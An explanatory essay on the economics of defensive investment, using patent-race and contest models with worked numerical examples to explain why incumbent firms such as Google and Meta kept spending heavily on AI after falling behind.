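# Defensive Investment in AI: How the Cost of Losing Keeps Trailing Firms Spending

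## Why trailing firms were expected to give up, and what the prediction leaves out

Defensive investment is spending to avoid losing profits a firm already earns, whether or not the spending brings in new ones. The idea comes from the economics of innovation, where it usually concerns incumbents, which are firms already earning profits in a market that a new technology threatens. In artificial intelligence (AI), the incumbents are companies such as Google, which earns most of its money from advertising, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. They compete with younger developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, that started with no such business to lose.

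Since the late 1970s, economists have modelled this kind of competition as a race. In the basic model, two firms pay for research, and the first to finish collects a prize, typically a patent. The other gets nothing and loses what it spent. In many versions of the model, a firm that falls well behind stops spending. But Google and Meta, which fell behind in AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, went on to spend far more on AI than before.

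### How a lead ends the race

The reasoning behind giving up is easiest to follow in a small model from *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983). Two firms each need a fixed number of steps to reach a patent. In each period, a firm can stand still, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It knows its rival's position at the end of the last period, but not what the rival is doing now. If both firms arrive in the same period, the one that has gone further gets the patent, and a coin toss settles an exact tie.

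Suppose, for illustration, that the patent is worth 20, a single step costs 1 and a double step costs 3. The leader has one step to go and the laggard, the firm with the worse technology, has two. If the leader were sure to take a single step, the laggard would pay 3 for a double step, tie, and have an even chance of winning the 20. So the leader sometimes takes a double step too, which shuts the laggard out. In equilibrium it does so 70% of the time, and the laggard's double step then returns 3 on average, the same as its cost. Being one step behind is therefore worth nothing. If the laggard is instead two steps behind, it will still be at least one step behind next period, whatever it spends now. Since that position is worth nothing, it quits at once, and the leader finishes in single steps at a cost of 1 each.

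Even if the patent's value doubles to 40, the leader sprints more often, so being one step behind is still worth nothing and a firm two steps behind still quits. Fudenberg and colleagues found that a bigger prize makes firms compete harder when they are level or one step apart, but has no effect once the gap is two steps or more.

On their account, a laggard will leave if it can never become the favourite, even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's. In their starkest example, research would be profitable for one firm but not for two, and neither can overtake the other. Both firms can then work out that the leader will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever its rival does. The laggard would have to leave at that point, so it leaves immediately, however small the leader's head start. But if a lucky breakthrough can put the laggard in front,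 or the laggard can catch up before the leader notices, it may have reason to go on.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, model two firms that take turns, each buying as much progress as it likes at its turn. Suppose firm A can reach the finish line in one move for less than the prize is worth to it, and firm B cannot. If B moved closer, A would finish at its next turn and B would have wasted its money. B therefore spends nothing, and A can proceed at the pace it would choose without a rival. The same reasoning, applied further back from the line, divides the track into zones where A is safe, zones where B is safe, and narrow zones between them where whichever firm moves first immediately buys enough progress to reach its own safe zone. Which zone the firms are in depends on each firm's distance from the line, how highly it values the prize, how patient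 it is and how efficient its research is.

Neither model has the laggard making a small effort, but models with uncertainty do. In *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), also by Harris and Vickers, research raises a firm's chance of progress without guaranteeing it. The leader makes the greater effort, and both firms' efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms increase their effort if the laggard draws level. Vickers had already computed a small case in his doctoral thesis, *Patent Races and Market Structure* (1985). The table gives each firm's research rate, as a multiple of the prize's value, when the leader has one stage left. The last chance of winning in the table is calculated from his rates.

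| Stages the laggard has left | Leader's rate | Laggard's rate | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (level) | 0.667 | 0.667 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.378 | 0.250 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.170 | 0.069 | 94% |

Costs in this example rise with the square of the rate, so a laggard two stages behind spends about 1% as much per unit of time as it would if the firms were level. The leader spends about 6% as much as it would if they were level.

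Economists use the term "discouragement effect" for cases where a competitor who is behind cuts its effort or quits because catching up is no longer worth the effort. Konrad (2012), in *Dynamic Contests and the Discouragement Effect*, identified this as a common pattern across several kinds of contest, meaning competitions in which even the losers use up the resources they commit. The term often also covers the leader easing off. Deng, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests*, describe how an early win discourages both sides, because the laggard has poor prospects and the leader faces less resistance. They also cite an exception called the last stand, in which a competitor close to defeat fights harder because losing would be so damaging.

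People in laboratory experiments give up less readily than the firms in the models. Daniel Zizzo tested the 1987 model in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment* and found only limited support for it. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were close behind, and the race did not move towards monopoly as the gap widened. In the two-stage bidding experiment reported in *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (2025), larger head starts reduced later bids, but by less than the equilibrium predicted and only when the head start was not too small. Participants who had already spent more also tended to bid more, and this sunk-cost effect was stronger among laggards than leaders. In the race Zizzo tested, the loser forfeits only what it spent. Laggards can therefore persist to some extent even without a penalty for losing, so a trailing firm's continued spending is, by itself, weak evidence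 of a defensive motive.

### The three payoffs

Whether a firm should keep competing depends on its payoff in each of three outcomes. Each payoff is the change from the firm's starting position, before subtracting the cost of research. If the firm wins, it gains W. If a rival wins, the firm loses L, the losing penalty. If the firm stops competing, it gets the dropout payoff D, which may also be a loss. The stake is the difference between the payoff from winning, W, and the payoff from losing, −L, so it equals W + L.

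Take a firm that would have to spend c to stay in the race and would then win with probability p. It should stay if

pW − (1 − p)L − c > D.

The basic race model sets both L and D to zero. This is harmless if zero means the firm's starting position and losing leaves the firm there. A start-up with no product is close to this case, because if it loses, it has spent money on research but had no existing profits to lose. Setting both values to zero is misleading when a rival's victory would destroy profits the firm already has, because losing then leaves the firm worse off than before the race, and quitting may do so too.

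Recent models of AI competition differ on this point. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats the race to artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) as close to winner-takes-all. The firm that deploys second expects a market share of about zero. This may be right about the new market, but if the loser also had an old market, the model leaves out what it has at stake there.

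In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that already have earnings. A firm that stops developing AI keeps earning from the technology it has built, but every advance by its rival reduces those earnings. The payoff from dropping out can therefore be a loss that grows as the rival advances. In their later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), each unit of rival progress cuts profit at a constant proportional rate. At a rate of 5%, chosen here for illustration, a firm that stood still while its rival advanced ten units would keep about 61% of its profit. However, neither model includes a direct cost of development, so neither can show when catching up becomes too expensive to attempt.

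### Penalties a firm can avoid by quitting

A penalty for losing can make a firm quit a race or stay in it, depending on whether quitting avoids the penalty. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that winning is worth 100 and staying in costs 20. With no penalty for losing, the firm should compete if its chance of winning is above 20%. Now add a penalty of 60 that applies only to firms that compete and lose, such as the damage to a company's reputation when its heavily advertised product fails. Because the firm can avoid this penalty by quitting, it should stay only if its chance is above 50%. If the firm instead loses the same 60 whether it quits or competes and loses, because its customers will leave for the winner either way, a chance above 12.5% is enough.

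Research on contest design supports the first half of this. Thomas and Wang (2013), in *Optimal punishment in contests with endogenous entry*, studied contests in which people choose whether to take part and the worst performer may be punished. A small punishment makes the weakest drop out and those of middling ability try less hard, while only the strongest try harder. *Punishment and accuracy level in contests*, a doctoral thesis on the same question, notes that punishing the bottom raises total effort when nobody can quit. *Robust prizes in all-pay contests with loss aversion* (2026) adds a case between the two, in which the best scheme for raising effort still singles out whoever comes last, but the organiser has to make the penalty milder when contestants dislike losing so much that they might not take part. All of this work concerns penalties that an organiser chooses, whereas no one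 designs the loss an incumbent suffers when its customers leave.

If a firm will lose L whether it is beaten or quits, the penalty affects its choices in the same way as a larger prize. Adding L to all of its payoffs leaves the comparisons between them unchanged, so the firm behaves as if it faced no penalty and were racing for a prize of W + L. The effect of a larger prize on a trailing firm differs between the race models. In the step model, it has no effect once the gap is two steps, because no firm can take more than two steps in a period and the leader can always respond. In the Harris and Vickers model, a firm can buy more ground at each turn, so one that values the prize more highly than its rival does can stay in from further back. The penalty's effect on a trailing AI developer therefore depends largely on whether the developer can buy progress quickly or the leader can match whatever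 it buys.

A race can also end with no winner. In what Vickers and Harris called an asymmetrical race, a challenger wants the patent and the incumbent wants only to stop the challenger getting it. The incumbent loses profits if the challenger wins, even if it never spent anything on the race, and keeps them if no one finishes. It can deter a challenger that is closer to the finish, because it only has to make the challenger's next move unprofitable and doesn't have to finish the race itself. But if the challenger gets far enough ahead, blocking it would cost more than the profits under threat, and the incumbent does better to stop spending and take the loss.

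Vickers also sketched a hybrid race in which the incumbent gains if it wins and is worse off if its rival does. This is closer to the position of the large AI firms, but his version leaves out uncertainty and discounting. It also allows the race to stall before anyone finishes, and a threatened incumbent in AI can hardly count on its rivals to stop.

### Behind in technology, ahead in the market

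A firm can be behind in technology but dominant in its product market. In 2023 many commentators thought Google was behind OpenAI in chatbots, while Google still handled the great majority of the world's web searches. In a race model, the technology gap determines a firm's distance from the finishing line, while its position in the product market affects its payoffs. A firm with a large business at risk can therefore have good reason to keep investing when a start-up equally far behind would stop.

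Product-market strength also raises the payoff from winning, which makes the defensive motive hard to isolate. Vickers gives the example of an established firm that could sell a new product through its existing sales network, while an entrant would have to build one. That advantage counts toward W, not the losing penalty. Google could similarly put a better model in front of people who already used its search engine every day. Its continued spending alone therefore doesn't show whether it was protecting existing profits or expecting to earn new ones.

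## How existing profits change an incumbent's reason to invest

An incumbent's existing profits can reduce or increase its reason to develop a new product, depending on whether a rival could launch the product first. If no rival could, the incumbent gains only the new product's profits minus those it loses from its old business. If a rival could, the incumbent may lose the old profits anyway, which gives it more reason to invest. Economists analysed the case without a rival in the 1960s and the case with one from the early 1980s. They disagreed about which effect would be stronger when the incumbent cannot tell how soon a rival will succeed.

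### Replacing one's own profits

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, compared what a cost-reducing invention is worth to a monopolist with what it is worth to an outside inventor who charges royalties to a competitive industry. Suppose, for illustration, that the invention cuts the unit cost of an existing product from 60 to 40, and that the number of units customers buy is 100 minus the price. Before the invention, the monopolist charges 80, sells 20 units and earns 400. Afterwards it charges 70, sells 30 and earns 900, so the invention is worth 500 to it. In a competitive industry, firms would have charged 60 before the invention, sold 40 units in total and made no profit. The inventor can charge them a royalty of 20 per unit and collect 800.

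If the cost falls to 10 instead, the best monopoly price is 55. Nobody using the old method can match that price, and economists call such an invention drastic. The monopolist and the outside inventor would each earn 2,025 from it, but the monopolist gains only 1,625 because it gives up its old profit of 400. Jean Tirole later named this the replacement effect, in which the incumbent has a weaker incentive to innovate because the new product displaces its own profits. The gap between the two incentives is widest for drastic inventions, where it equals the entire old profit. Existing profits reduce the incentive proportionally more for small improvements, though. The outside inventor's incentive is 1.6 times the monopolist's in the first case and about 1.25 times in the second.

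In Arrow's monopoly case, only the monopolist can invent. Arrow considered a temporary monopoly, which newcomers can challenge with their own innovations, closer to competition. The large AI incumbents therefore fall outside his monopoly case, because OpenAI and others could enter the market regardless of what Google did.

*Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of the field by Gilbert (2006), explains that Arrow's ranking is also less secure for new products than for cheaper ways of making old ones. Competitors that sell distinctive products also have some existing profits that a new product would replace. A monopolist can keep both products on sale and charge more to customers who will pay more, which a newcomer with only the new product cannot do. The monopolist can then gain more than the newcomer, even if every customer prefers the new product. Arrow's ranking holds again if the new product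 makes the old one obsolete.

### Pre-empting a rival

*Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1982), by Richard Gilbert and David Newbery, models an incumbent monopolist and a potential entrant bidding for a patent on a substitute for the incumbent's product. The higher bidder is certain to get the patent, and only the winner pays.

In an invented example, where each figure is the present value of all future profits, an incumbent earns 100 and would earn 110 with a new patented product. If a rival gets the product, the incumbent earns 40 and the rival 50. Without a rival, the incumbent would pay at most 10 for the product, the difference between 110 and 100. This is its profit incentive. If a rival is bidding, losing would leave the incumbent with 40 instead of 110, so it would pay up to 70. This is the competitive threat. The rival earns nothing without the patent, so it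 would pay up to 50. The incumbent therefore wins the auction at a price of about 50, five times what the product would have been worth to it without a rival.

In the terms of the previous section, W is 10 and the losing penalty L is 60. The competitive threat is the stake, W + L, which is 70. The incumbent can outbid the rival for the patent because one firm selling both products earns 110, while two competing firms earn 90 between them. After winning the patent, the incumbent may not use it. If the invention is drastic, the incumbent loses its advantage, because a winning rival would earn as much as a winning incumbent, so both would bid the same amount.

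The auction is a simplification, since firms do not get their research money back when they lose. If both sides forfeit what they spend, the result depends on who commits first, as Vickers showed. An incumbent that commits first has to spend 50 to keep the rival out. A rival that has to commit first spends nothing, because it knows the incumbent will beat any bid it can afford. The incumbent then wins at almost no cost. The stake is 70 in both cases, so a large stake shows that an incumbent has reason to outspend a rival, but not how much it will have to spend.

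Pre-emption is also harder if there is more than one way into the market. If any one of several patents would let the rival in, the incumbent has to pay 50 for each of them, because the rival would pay that much for whichever patent was left. Two patents would cost 100, more than the 70 at stake, so the incumbent does better to let the rival enter. Even an incumbent that buys every patent this year may face new ones next year. A company doesn't need any particular patent to compete with Google, so Google can improve its own product but can't buy up every route into the market.

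Several incumbents may be less effective than one at keeping a newcomer out, because each benefits if another pays to do it and so has some reason to leave it to the others. Vickers also found that in some oligopolies a newcomer will outbid the existing firms for a patent if the invention lowers costs only slightly. Such a patent adds a little to an incumbent's profit but gives a newcomer nearly the whole profit of an established firm.

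### When the rival's arrival is uncertain

Jennifer Reinganum replied to Gilbert and Newbery in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly* (1983). In her model, a firm that spends more on research is likely to succeed sooner but can't be sure of finishing first. The incumbent keeps earning its current profits until some firm succeeds. Doing more research improves its chance of winning but also shortens how long it can expect those profits to last, a drawback the challenger doesn't face because it has no current profits.

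Reinganum proved that when an innovation is drastic, the challenger does more research than the incumbent and is more likely to win. The same holds for some innovations that fall just short of drastic. When there are several identical challengers, the incumbent is less likely to win than any one of them. Against four, for example, its chance is below one in five.

Beath, Katsoulacos and Ulph (1989), in *Strategic R&D Policy*, analysed a race of the same general type and traced its outcome to the relative strength of the profit incentive and the competitive threat. A small calculation with the earlier figures shows how the two combine. Let r be the rate at which the incumbent discounts future profits, and h the rival's chance of success per year, so that the average wait for the rival is 1/h years. If the incumbent does no research, its position is worth

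(100r + 40h) / (r + h).

Having the new product today would be worth 110. The gain from having it, compared with doing nothing, is therefore

(10r + 70h) / (r + h),

an average of the profit incentive and the competitive threat in which the threat counts for more as the rival gets closer. The table uses a discount rate of 10% a year. Its last column repeats the calculation for a new product that would earn the incumbent only 80.

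| Average wait for the rival's product | Incumbent's gain if the product earns it 110 | Incumbent's gain if the product earns it 80 |
|---|---|---|
| No rival | 10 | −20 |
| 50 years | 20 | −10 |
| 20 years | 30 | 0 |
| 10 years | 40 | 10 |
| 5 years | 50 | 20 |
| 2 years | 60 | 30 |
| Launch is imminent | 70 | 40 |

The rival's gain is 50 in every row because it earns nothing without the product. With a product worth 110, the rival has more to gain than the incumbent if the rival's success is more than five years away on average, and less if it is sooner. If the innovation is drastic, meaning that whichever firm gets it earns 110 and the other earns nothing, the incumbent's gain is a weighted average of 10 and 110. This is less than the rival's gain of 110 unless the rival is about to launch, which explains Reinganum's result. The table takes the rival's speed as given, whereas in her model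 each firm also adjusts to the other.

Reinganum attributed her disagreement with Gilbert and Newbery to uncertainty. They attributed it to the order of moves, because their incumbent could in effect commit first and hers could not. They also gave an example with simultaneous moves and no uncertainty in which the challenger was more likely to win. Vickers concluded that uncertainty and the order of moves both matter. The size of the innovation also matters. Gilbert reports that when the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one, the incumbent invests at more than twice the entrant's rate in plausible numerical examples, even with Reinganum's kind of uncertainty.

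Etro's *Innovation by Leaders* makes a stronger case for investment by the incumbent. It assumes that anyone may join the race and that the incumbent commits to its research spending first. Outsiders then join until one more would only break even. If the incumbent spends more, fewer outsiders join, so its own research no longer hastens the end of its current profits. The replacement effect disappears, and the incumbent has more reason to invest than any outsider. This result depends on outsiders believing that the incumbent will keep spending. An incumbent that has put off investing for years may struggle to convince them.

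### Delay followed by heavy spending

The last column of the table describes an incumbent that would prefer the new product not to exist. With no rival in the market, launching it would reduce the incumbent's profits from 100 to 80, so the incumbent would not launch even if the research were free. This remains true while it expects a rival to take more than 20 years on average. If a rival then demonstrates a working product and the incumbent lowers its estimate from 20 years to two, the most it would pay to have the product rises from zero to 30. Once the rival's launch is certain and close, that maximum is 40, the difference between earning 80 with the product and 40 without it.

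An incumbent in this position can therefore look complacent for years and then start spending heavily within months, without any change in its management or its opinion of the technology. It would still prefer the old market to the new product, but it can no longer keep the old market by waiting.

The spending may come too late. The rival can outbid the incumbent for the product, because it would pay up to 50 and the incumbent only 40. The condition that protected Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent no longer holds, because one firm with the new product now earns 80, less than the 90 that two competing firms would earn between them. If the rival has used the delay to build a lead, catching up may also cost more than the 40 the incumbent would gain. The incumbent should then accept the loss, although it has far more at risk than when it was ignoring the technology.

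An incumbent with a patent on the new product could avoid this by leaving the patent unused. It would keep earning 100, so it would bid up to 60 for the patent, more than the rival's 50. The pattern of delay and late spending therefore applies when shelving the technology doesn't keep others out. This is usually true in AI, where a company can hold back its own chatbot but not anyone else's.

An incumbent may suddenly spend more after a rival's launch even if it had no financial reason to avoid launching first. The launch may also have shown that customers wanted the product, which would raise the payoff from winning. In the first version of the example, where the product earns the incumbent 110, the same news about the rival raises the incumbent's gain from 30 to 60. Both incumbents increase their spending, but only one had a financial reason to avoid launching first. Telling them apart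 requires knowing whether the new product earns more or less than the business it replaces. For Google, that depends largely on how much revenue AI search brings in compared with ordinary search.

### Licensing and imitation

An incumbent that loses the race may still be able to buy or copy the winner's technology. Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive Patenting and the Persistence of Monopoly"*, pointed out that the argument for pre-emption assumes the winner cannot transfer the patent. In the first version of the example, the two firms earn a total of 90 if they compete, but the incumbent would earn 110 alone. If the rival wins the patent, it can sell the incumbent exclusive rights for between 50 and 70, and both will earn more than if they competed.

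If they agree on 60, the incumbent is left with 50 after paying, so its losing penalty falls from 60 to 50 and its stake from 70 to 60. The rival's reward for winning rises from 50 to 60. Both firms now have 60 at stake, so the patent goes to whichever is more efficient at research. The option to buy the technology later removes the incumbent's reason to outbid the rival, even though losing would still cost it half of what it had.

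Gilbert and Newbery replied that firms able to negotiate over a patent could also negotiate before the race is over, with the incumbent buying the rival's research inputs. Vickers thought both kinds of deal would often conflict with competition law, because their purpose is to preserve a monopoly. Buying the rival outright is also futile if many other rivals remain. Vickers sided with Gilbert and Newbery in most cases, partly because he expected incumbents to be at least as good at research as newcomers. That assumption is weaker for an AI incumbent whose technology is behind.

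Katz and Shapiro (1987), in *R&D Rivalry with Licensing or Imitation*, studied a race between two firms in which the innovation can spread to the losing firm, which may then benefit from it. Suppose the rival in the example launches first, but the incumbent can copy the product quickly enough to keep profits of 90. The losing penalty falls from 60 to 10, and the competitive threat falls from 70 to 20. If copying is so easy that the incumbent ends up with 105, it is better off than before the rival's discovery. It gives up only 5 by letting the rival go first, and will do so if its own research would cost more than that.

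Katz and Shapiro found that industry leaders tend to develop minor innovations, but develop major ones only if imitation is difficult. Easy copying can therefore improve an incumbent's prospects while reducing its spending. An AI company that expects to match a competitor's model within a few months loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to spend money trying to be first. However, firms can make copying harder by keeping their progress secret. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, found that very large rewards for winning can discourage firms from disclosing interim advances.

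A trailing firm can rely least on licensing when the penalty for losing is largest. *On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) models two producers who can license an innovation for a fixed fee. In the model, equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations, but the owner of a major one keeps it. A firm whose technology can take the whole market has little reason to share it, because competition would reduce total profits and the loser could not pay enough to make up the difference. The model assumes that both firms sell the same product. A developer has more reason to license its model to a company that mainly sells something else, and Apple's licensing deal is closer to that case.

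### Evidence from disk drives and British industry

The hard disk drive industry is a useful test because its products changed several times, from 14-inch drives to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches, and many incumbents had to decide whether to follow. Only about half of the incumbents ever produced the next generation, and those that did started about two years after the entrants. In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) used yearly trade reports to assemble 1,378 records, each covering one firm in one year, and focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives between 1981 and 1998.

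Three forces could explain when the incumbents started making the new drives. Sales of the new drives would cannibalise sales of the old ones, which is the replacement effect. An early launch might pre-empt competitors. And innovation might cost incumbents more or less than it cost entrants. Igami first estimated how readily customers switched between the two sizes, which determines how many of an incumbent's old sales its new drives would replace. He then used prices and quantities to work out production costs, and used these to calculate the profits that firms would earn with any given number of competitors, and so how much each additional producer of the new drives would reduce the others' profits.

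He put these profits into a model in which firms look ahead and decide each year whether to enter, leave, carry on or launch the new product. He then estimated the one-off cost of innovating, separately for incumbents and entrants, by finding the figures that best explained firms' actual decisions. Finally, he reran the industry's history with firms ignoring one of the three forces at a time.

The incumbents turned out to have a strong motive to pre-empt and a substantial cost advantage over entrants, but they were still late. In the 2013 draft, cannibalisation explains at least 51% of the gap in timing between incumbents and entrants. In the final version, published in 2017, Igami suggested that some of what earlier researchers had attributed to organisational inertia, such as bureaucracy and slow decisions, may have been a response to cannibalisation.

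A threat to existing profits does not always make incumbents move early, even where the motive to pre-empt rivals is strong. The number of competitors may be part of the reason. Over 23 years, 178 firms made disk drives, so an incumbent that discouraged one entrant still had to face the others. Few companies can pay to train a leading AI model, so an incumbent's investment might have more effect on who remains in the market. However, Igami measured when firms launched a product, not how much they spent after falling behind, so an incumbent that launched two years late could still have invested heavily afterward.

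An incumbent's response to entry also depends on whether investing would save its market. Aghion, Blundell and colleagues (2009), in *The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity*, argued that a threat of entry encourages innovation in industries close to the technological frontier and discourages it in industries far behind. Using the earlier figures, suppose there is a 50% chance that a technically advanced entrant appears. An incumbent that does not innovate can expect an average of 70, since it earns 100 without entry and 40 with it. If it is near the frontier, innovating keeps the entrant out and secures 110, a gain of 40 compared with 10 when there was no threat. If it is far behind, the entrant will beat it even if it innovates. Innovating then brings 110 only if no entrant appears, for an average of 75, so the gain falls to 5.

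Aghion and colleagues tested this on British data for 1987 to 1993, measuring how incumbents' patenting and productivity changed after foreign firms set up new operations in their industry. Because an industry's prospects might affect both entry and innovation, they used Thatcher-era policy reforms, which changed how easily firms could enter, to isolate the effect of entry. As the theory predicted, more entry led to more patenting and faster productivity growth among incumbents in advanced industries, but not in lagging ones.

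This study measures an industry's distance from the world's best technology, which doesn't correspond exactly to one AI company's distance from the leader. Patents and productivity also don't measure spending directly. But in the numerical example, the threat of entry quadruples one incumbent's gain from innovating and halves the other's, even though both have the same 60 to lose. If this reasoning carries over to AI, competition from OpenAI would lead an incumbent to invest more only if it was close enough for the investment to keep customers it would otherwise lose.

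## How a losing penalty changes spending and exit in a single contest

In Gilbert and Newbery's auction, the higher bidder always gets the patent. An AI developer that outspends its rivals only improves its chances, and it doesn't get its money back if it loses. Economists often model such competition as a contest in which each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. The model has no stages, so it can't show how a race unfolds, but it gives simple formulas for how much a losing penalty adds to a firm's spending and how weak a firm can become before it should quit.

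### Buying a better chance of winning

Suppose firm 1 spends x1 and firm 2 spends x2. Each dollar from firm 1 is θ times as effective as a dollar from firm 2, so a θ below 1 means that firm 1 has the worse technology. Firm 1's chance of winning is

p = θx1 / (θx1 + x2).

Gordon Tullock introduced the basic version in 1980, with equally effective contestants. In *Asymmetries in Rent-Seeking* (2013), Dari-Mattiacci, Langlais and colleagues survey later versions with unequal contestants. They distinguish a contestant's strength, which θ measures here, from its motivation, the value it places on winning. They report that greater strength on one side can offset greater motivation on the other.

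In this model, a firm's motivation is its stake, S = W + L. If a firm suffers the losing penalty L even when it drops out, Firm 1's expected payoff relative to its starting position is −L + pS1 − x1.

An extra dollar from firm 1 raises its chance of winning by θx2/(θx1 + x2)². The firm should keep spending until that increase, multiplied by its stake, is worth exactly one dollar. Firm 2 faces the same choice, so in equilibrium

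θx2S1 / (θx1 + x2)² = 1 and θx1S2 / (θx1 + x2)² = 1.

It follows that x2S1 = x1S2, which means that the firms' spending is in the same proportion as their stakes. Substituting this back gives three results for firm 1:

- its chance of winning is θS1 / (θS1 + S2);
- its spending is θS1²S2 / (θS1 + S2)², which equals p(1 − p)S1;
- its gain over dropping out is pS1 − p(1 − p)S1, which equals p²S1.

The penalty enters these formulas only as part of the stake. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2010), in *A generalized Tullock contest*, reach the same conclusion for two identical contestants whose payoff from losing may be negative. Each spends a quarter of the difference between its payoffs from winning and losing. In this model, an incumbent that spends twice as much as a newcomer therefore has twice as much at stake, whichever firm has the better technology.

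### An incumbent with 140 to lose

In an invented example, a newcomer gains 100 if it wins and loses only what it spends if it fails. An incumbent gains 60 if it wins. Their technology is equally good, so θ is 1. The table compares an incumbent with no losing penalty to one that loses 140 if the newcomer wins.

| | No losing penalty | Losing penalty of 140 |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's stake | 60 | 200 |
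| Incumbent's chance of winning | 37.5% | 66.7% |
| Incumbent's spending | 14.1 | 44.4 |
| Newcomer's spending | 23.4 | 22.2 |
| Incumbent's expected result | +8.4 | −51.1 |
| Incumbent's result if it drops out | 0 | −140 |
| Highest fixed cost the incumbent would bear to compete | 8.4 | 88.9 |
| Highest fixed cost the newcomer would bear to compete | 39.1 | 11.1 |

The penalty leaves the incumbent much worse off and much less willing to quit. If it competes, it will end 51.1 below its starting point on average, but dropping out would cost it 140. It would therefore pay up to 88.9 to become able to compete, for example by building a research team, before spending anything on the contest itself.

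The incumbent's penalty hardly changes what the newcomer spends, but it cuts the newcomer's expected gain from 39.1 to 11.1. Suppose each firm has to pay a fixed cost of 20 to take part. Without the penalty, only the incumbent would drop out, but the penalty keeps it in and makes the newcomer drop out instead. An incumbent's fear of losing can therefore drive away a rival that is just as good at research, if the rival expects the incumbent to compete.

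Comparing an incumbent's AI spending with its AI profits can be a misleading way to judge whether the spending makes sense. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is in a financial bubble, treats cloud companies' capital spending (their spending on long-lived assets such as data centres) as partly defensive, because a company that doesn't invest may lose business customers. It also sets out a simple payback test, in which AI revenue has to cover the yearly cost of replacing the equipment, the running costs and a return on the capital. The incumbent in the example would fail this kind of test because it spends 44.4 for a two-thirds chance of gaining 60, which is an expected new profit of 40. The spending is worthwhile only because it also gives a two-thirds chance of avoiding a loss of 140, which is worth another 93.3.

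*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* also warns that defensive investment can destroy value if it earns low returns. This is consistent with the example, in which the incumbent's shareholders can expect to be poorer than before the newcomer appeared, even though its managers are making the best choice available.

The incumbent would do better to leave than to compete if it could limit its loss to less than 51.1 by selling the threatened business or licensing the winner's technology.

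### When weaker technology outweighs a larger stake

The next table keeps the incumbent's stake at 200 and makes its spending less effective.

| θ | Incumbent's chance of winning | Incumbent's spending | Newcomer's spending | Incumbent's gain over dropping out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 44.4 | 22.2 | 88.9 |
| 0.5 | 50.0% | 50.0 | 25.0 | 50.0 |
| 0.25 | 33.3% | 44.4 | 22.2 | 22.2 |
| 0.1 | 16.7% | 27.8 | 13.9 | 5.6 |
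| 0.05 | 9.1% | 16.5 | 8.3 | 1.7 |

A moderate technical weakness makes this incumbent spend more. With equal technology, its larger stake makes it the favourite. When its dollars are half as effective, the two sides are evenly matched, and an extra dollar affects the result more than it would in a one-sided contest. If its dollars are less effective than that, its spending falls as its chances get worse.

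The level of θ at which the threatened incumbent's weakness outweighs its larger stake depends on the measure. The incumbent with no penalty and equal technology had a 37.5% chance of winning, spent 14.1 and would pay a fixed cost of up to 8.4 to stay in. The threatened incumbent is less likely to win than that firm once θ falls below 0.3, and less willing to pay a fixed cost once θ falls below about 0.13. But its spending doesn't fall below 14.1 until θ is about 0.04, when the newcomer's dollars are about 24 times as effective as its own.

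High spending is therefore a poor sign that a threatened firm will stay in the contest. At a θ of 0.1, the incumbent spends 27.8, twice as much as it would with equal technology and nothing to lose. Yet it is only 5.6 better off than if it dropped out, so if the cost of taking part rises by 6, its best choice is to spend nothing.

In the lottery-style contest, even a small effort has some chance of winning, which helps weak competitors. In an all-pay auction, the greatest effective effort always wins and every contestant pays. Betto and Thomas (2024), in *Asymmetric all-pay auctions with spillovers*, recall the standard result that, of two unequal contestants, only the one with the lower cost relative to the value of the prize can expect to gain from competing. The threatened incumbent is that contestant when θ is above 0.5. At a θ of 1, it gains 100 over dropping out, more than in the lottery-style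 contest. Below 0.5, it gains nothing on average and won't pay any fixed cost. At 0.25, it spends nothing half the time and an average of 100 the other half, so its rival can't predict its spending.

An AI market probably lies somewhere between the two models. If customers switch to whichever product is slightly better, the all-pay auction is the closer model, and a technically weak incumbent has little reason to stay. If habit and existing distribution keep many customers in place, the lottery-style contest is closer, because a second-best product still has a fair chance.

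People in experiments don't always respond to a disadvantage as either model predicts. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues compared two-player laboratory contests in which the players had different resources, abilities or possible outcomes. Total effort was highest when abilities differed, and the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively. The formulas predict instead that, with equal stakes, unequal ability reduces both players' effort.

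### When spending changes the size of the loss

In the contest described so far, spending affects only who wins. In practice, an incumbent will probably lose more customers to an excellent rival product than to a mediocre one, so its penalty for losing grows with the rival's spending. The winner's research can also help the loser, if the loser can learn from it.

In Chowdhury and Sheremeta's model, the winner's spending can either hurt or help the loser. Two identical firms with stakes of 100 would each spend 25 in the basic contest. Each spends 28.6 if every dollar the winner spends costs the loser another 50 cents, and 22.2 if every dollar benefits the loser by 50 cents instead.

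Spending also depends on who bears the loss when a firm fails. Chowdhury and Sheremeta restate a case, first studied by Skaperdas and Gan, in which entrepreneurs borrow to fund their research and go bankrupt without repaying if they lose. Each then spends a third of the prize instead of a quarter. A start-up that funds its research with other people's money may therefore spend more than its own stake would suggest, even with no existing business to defend.

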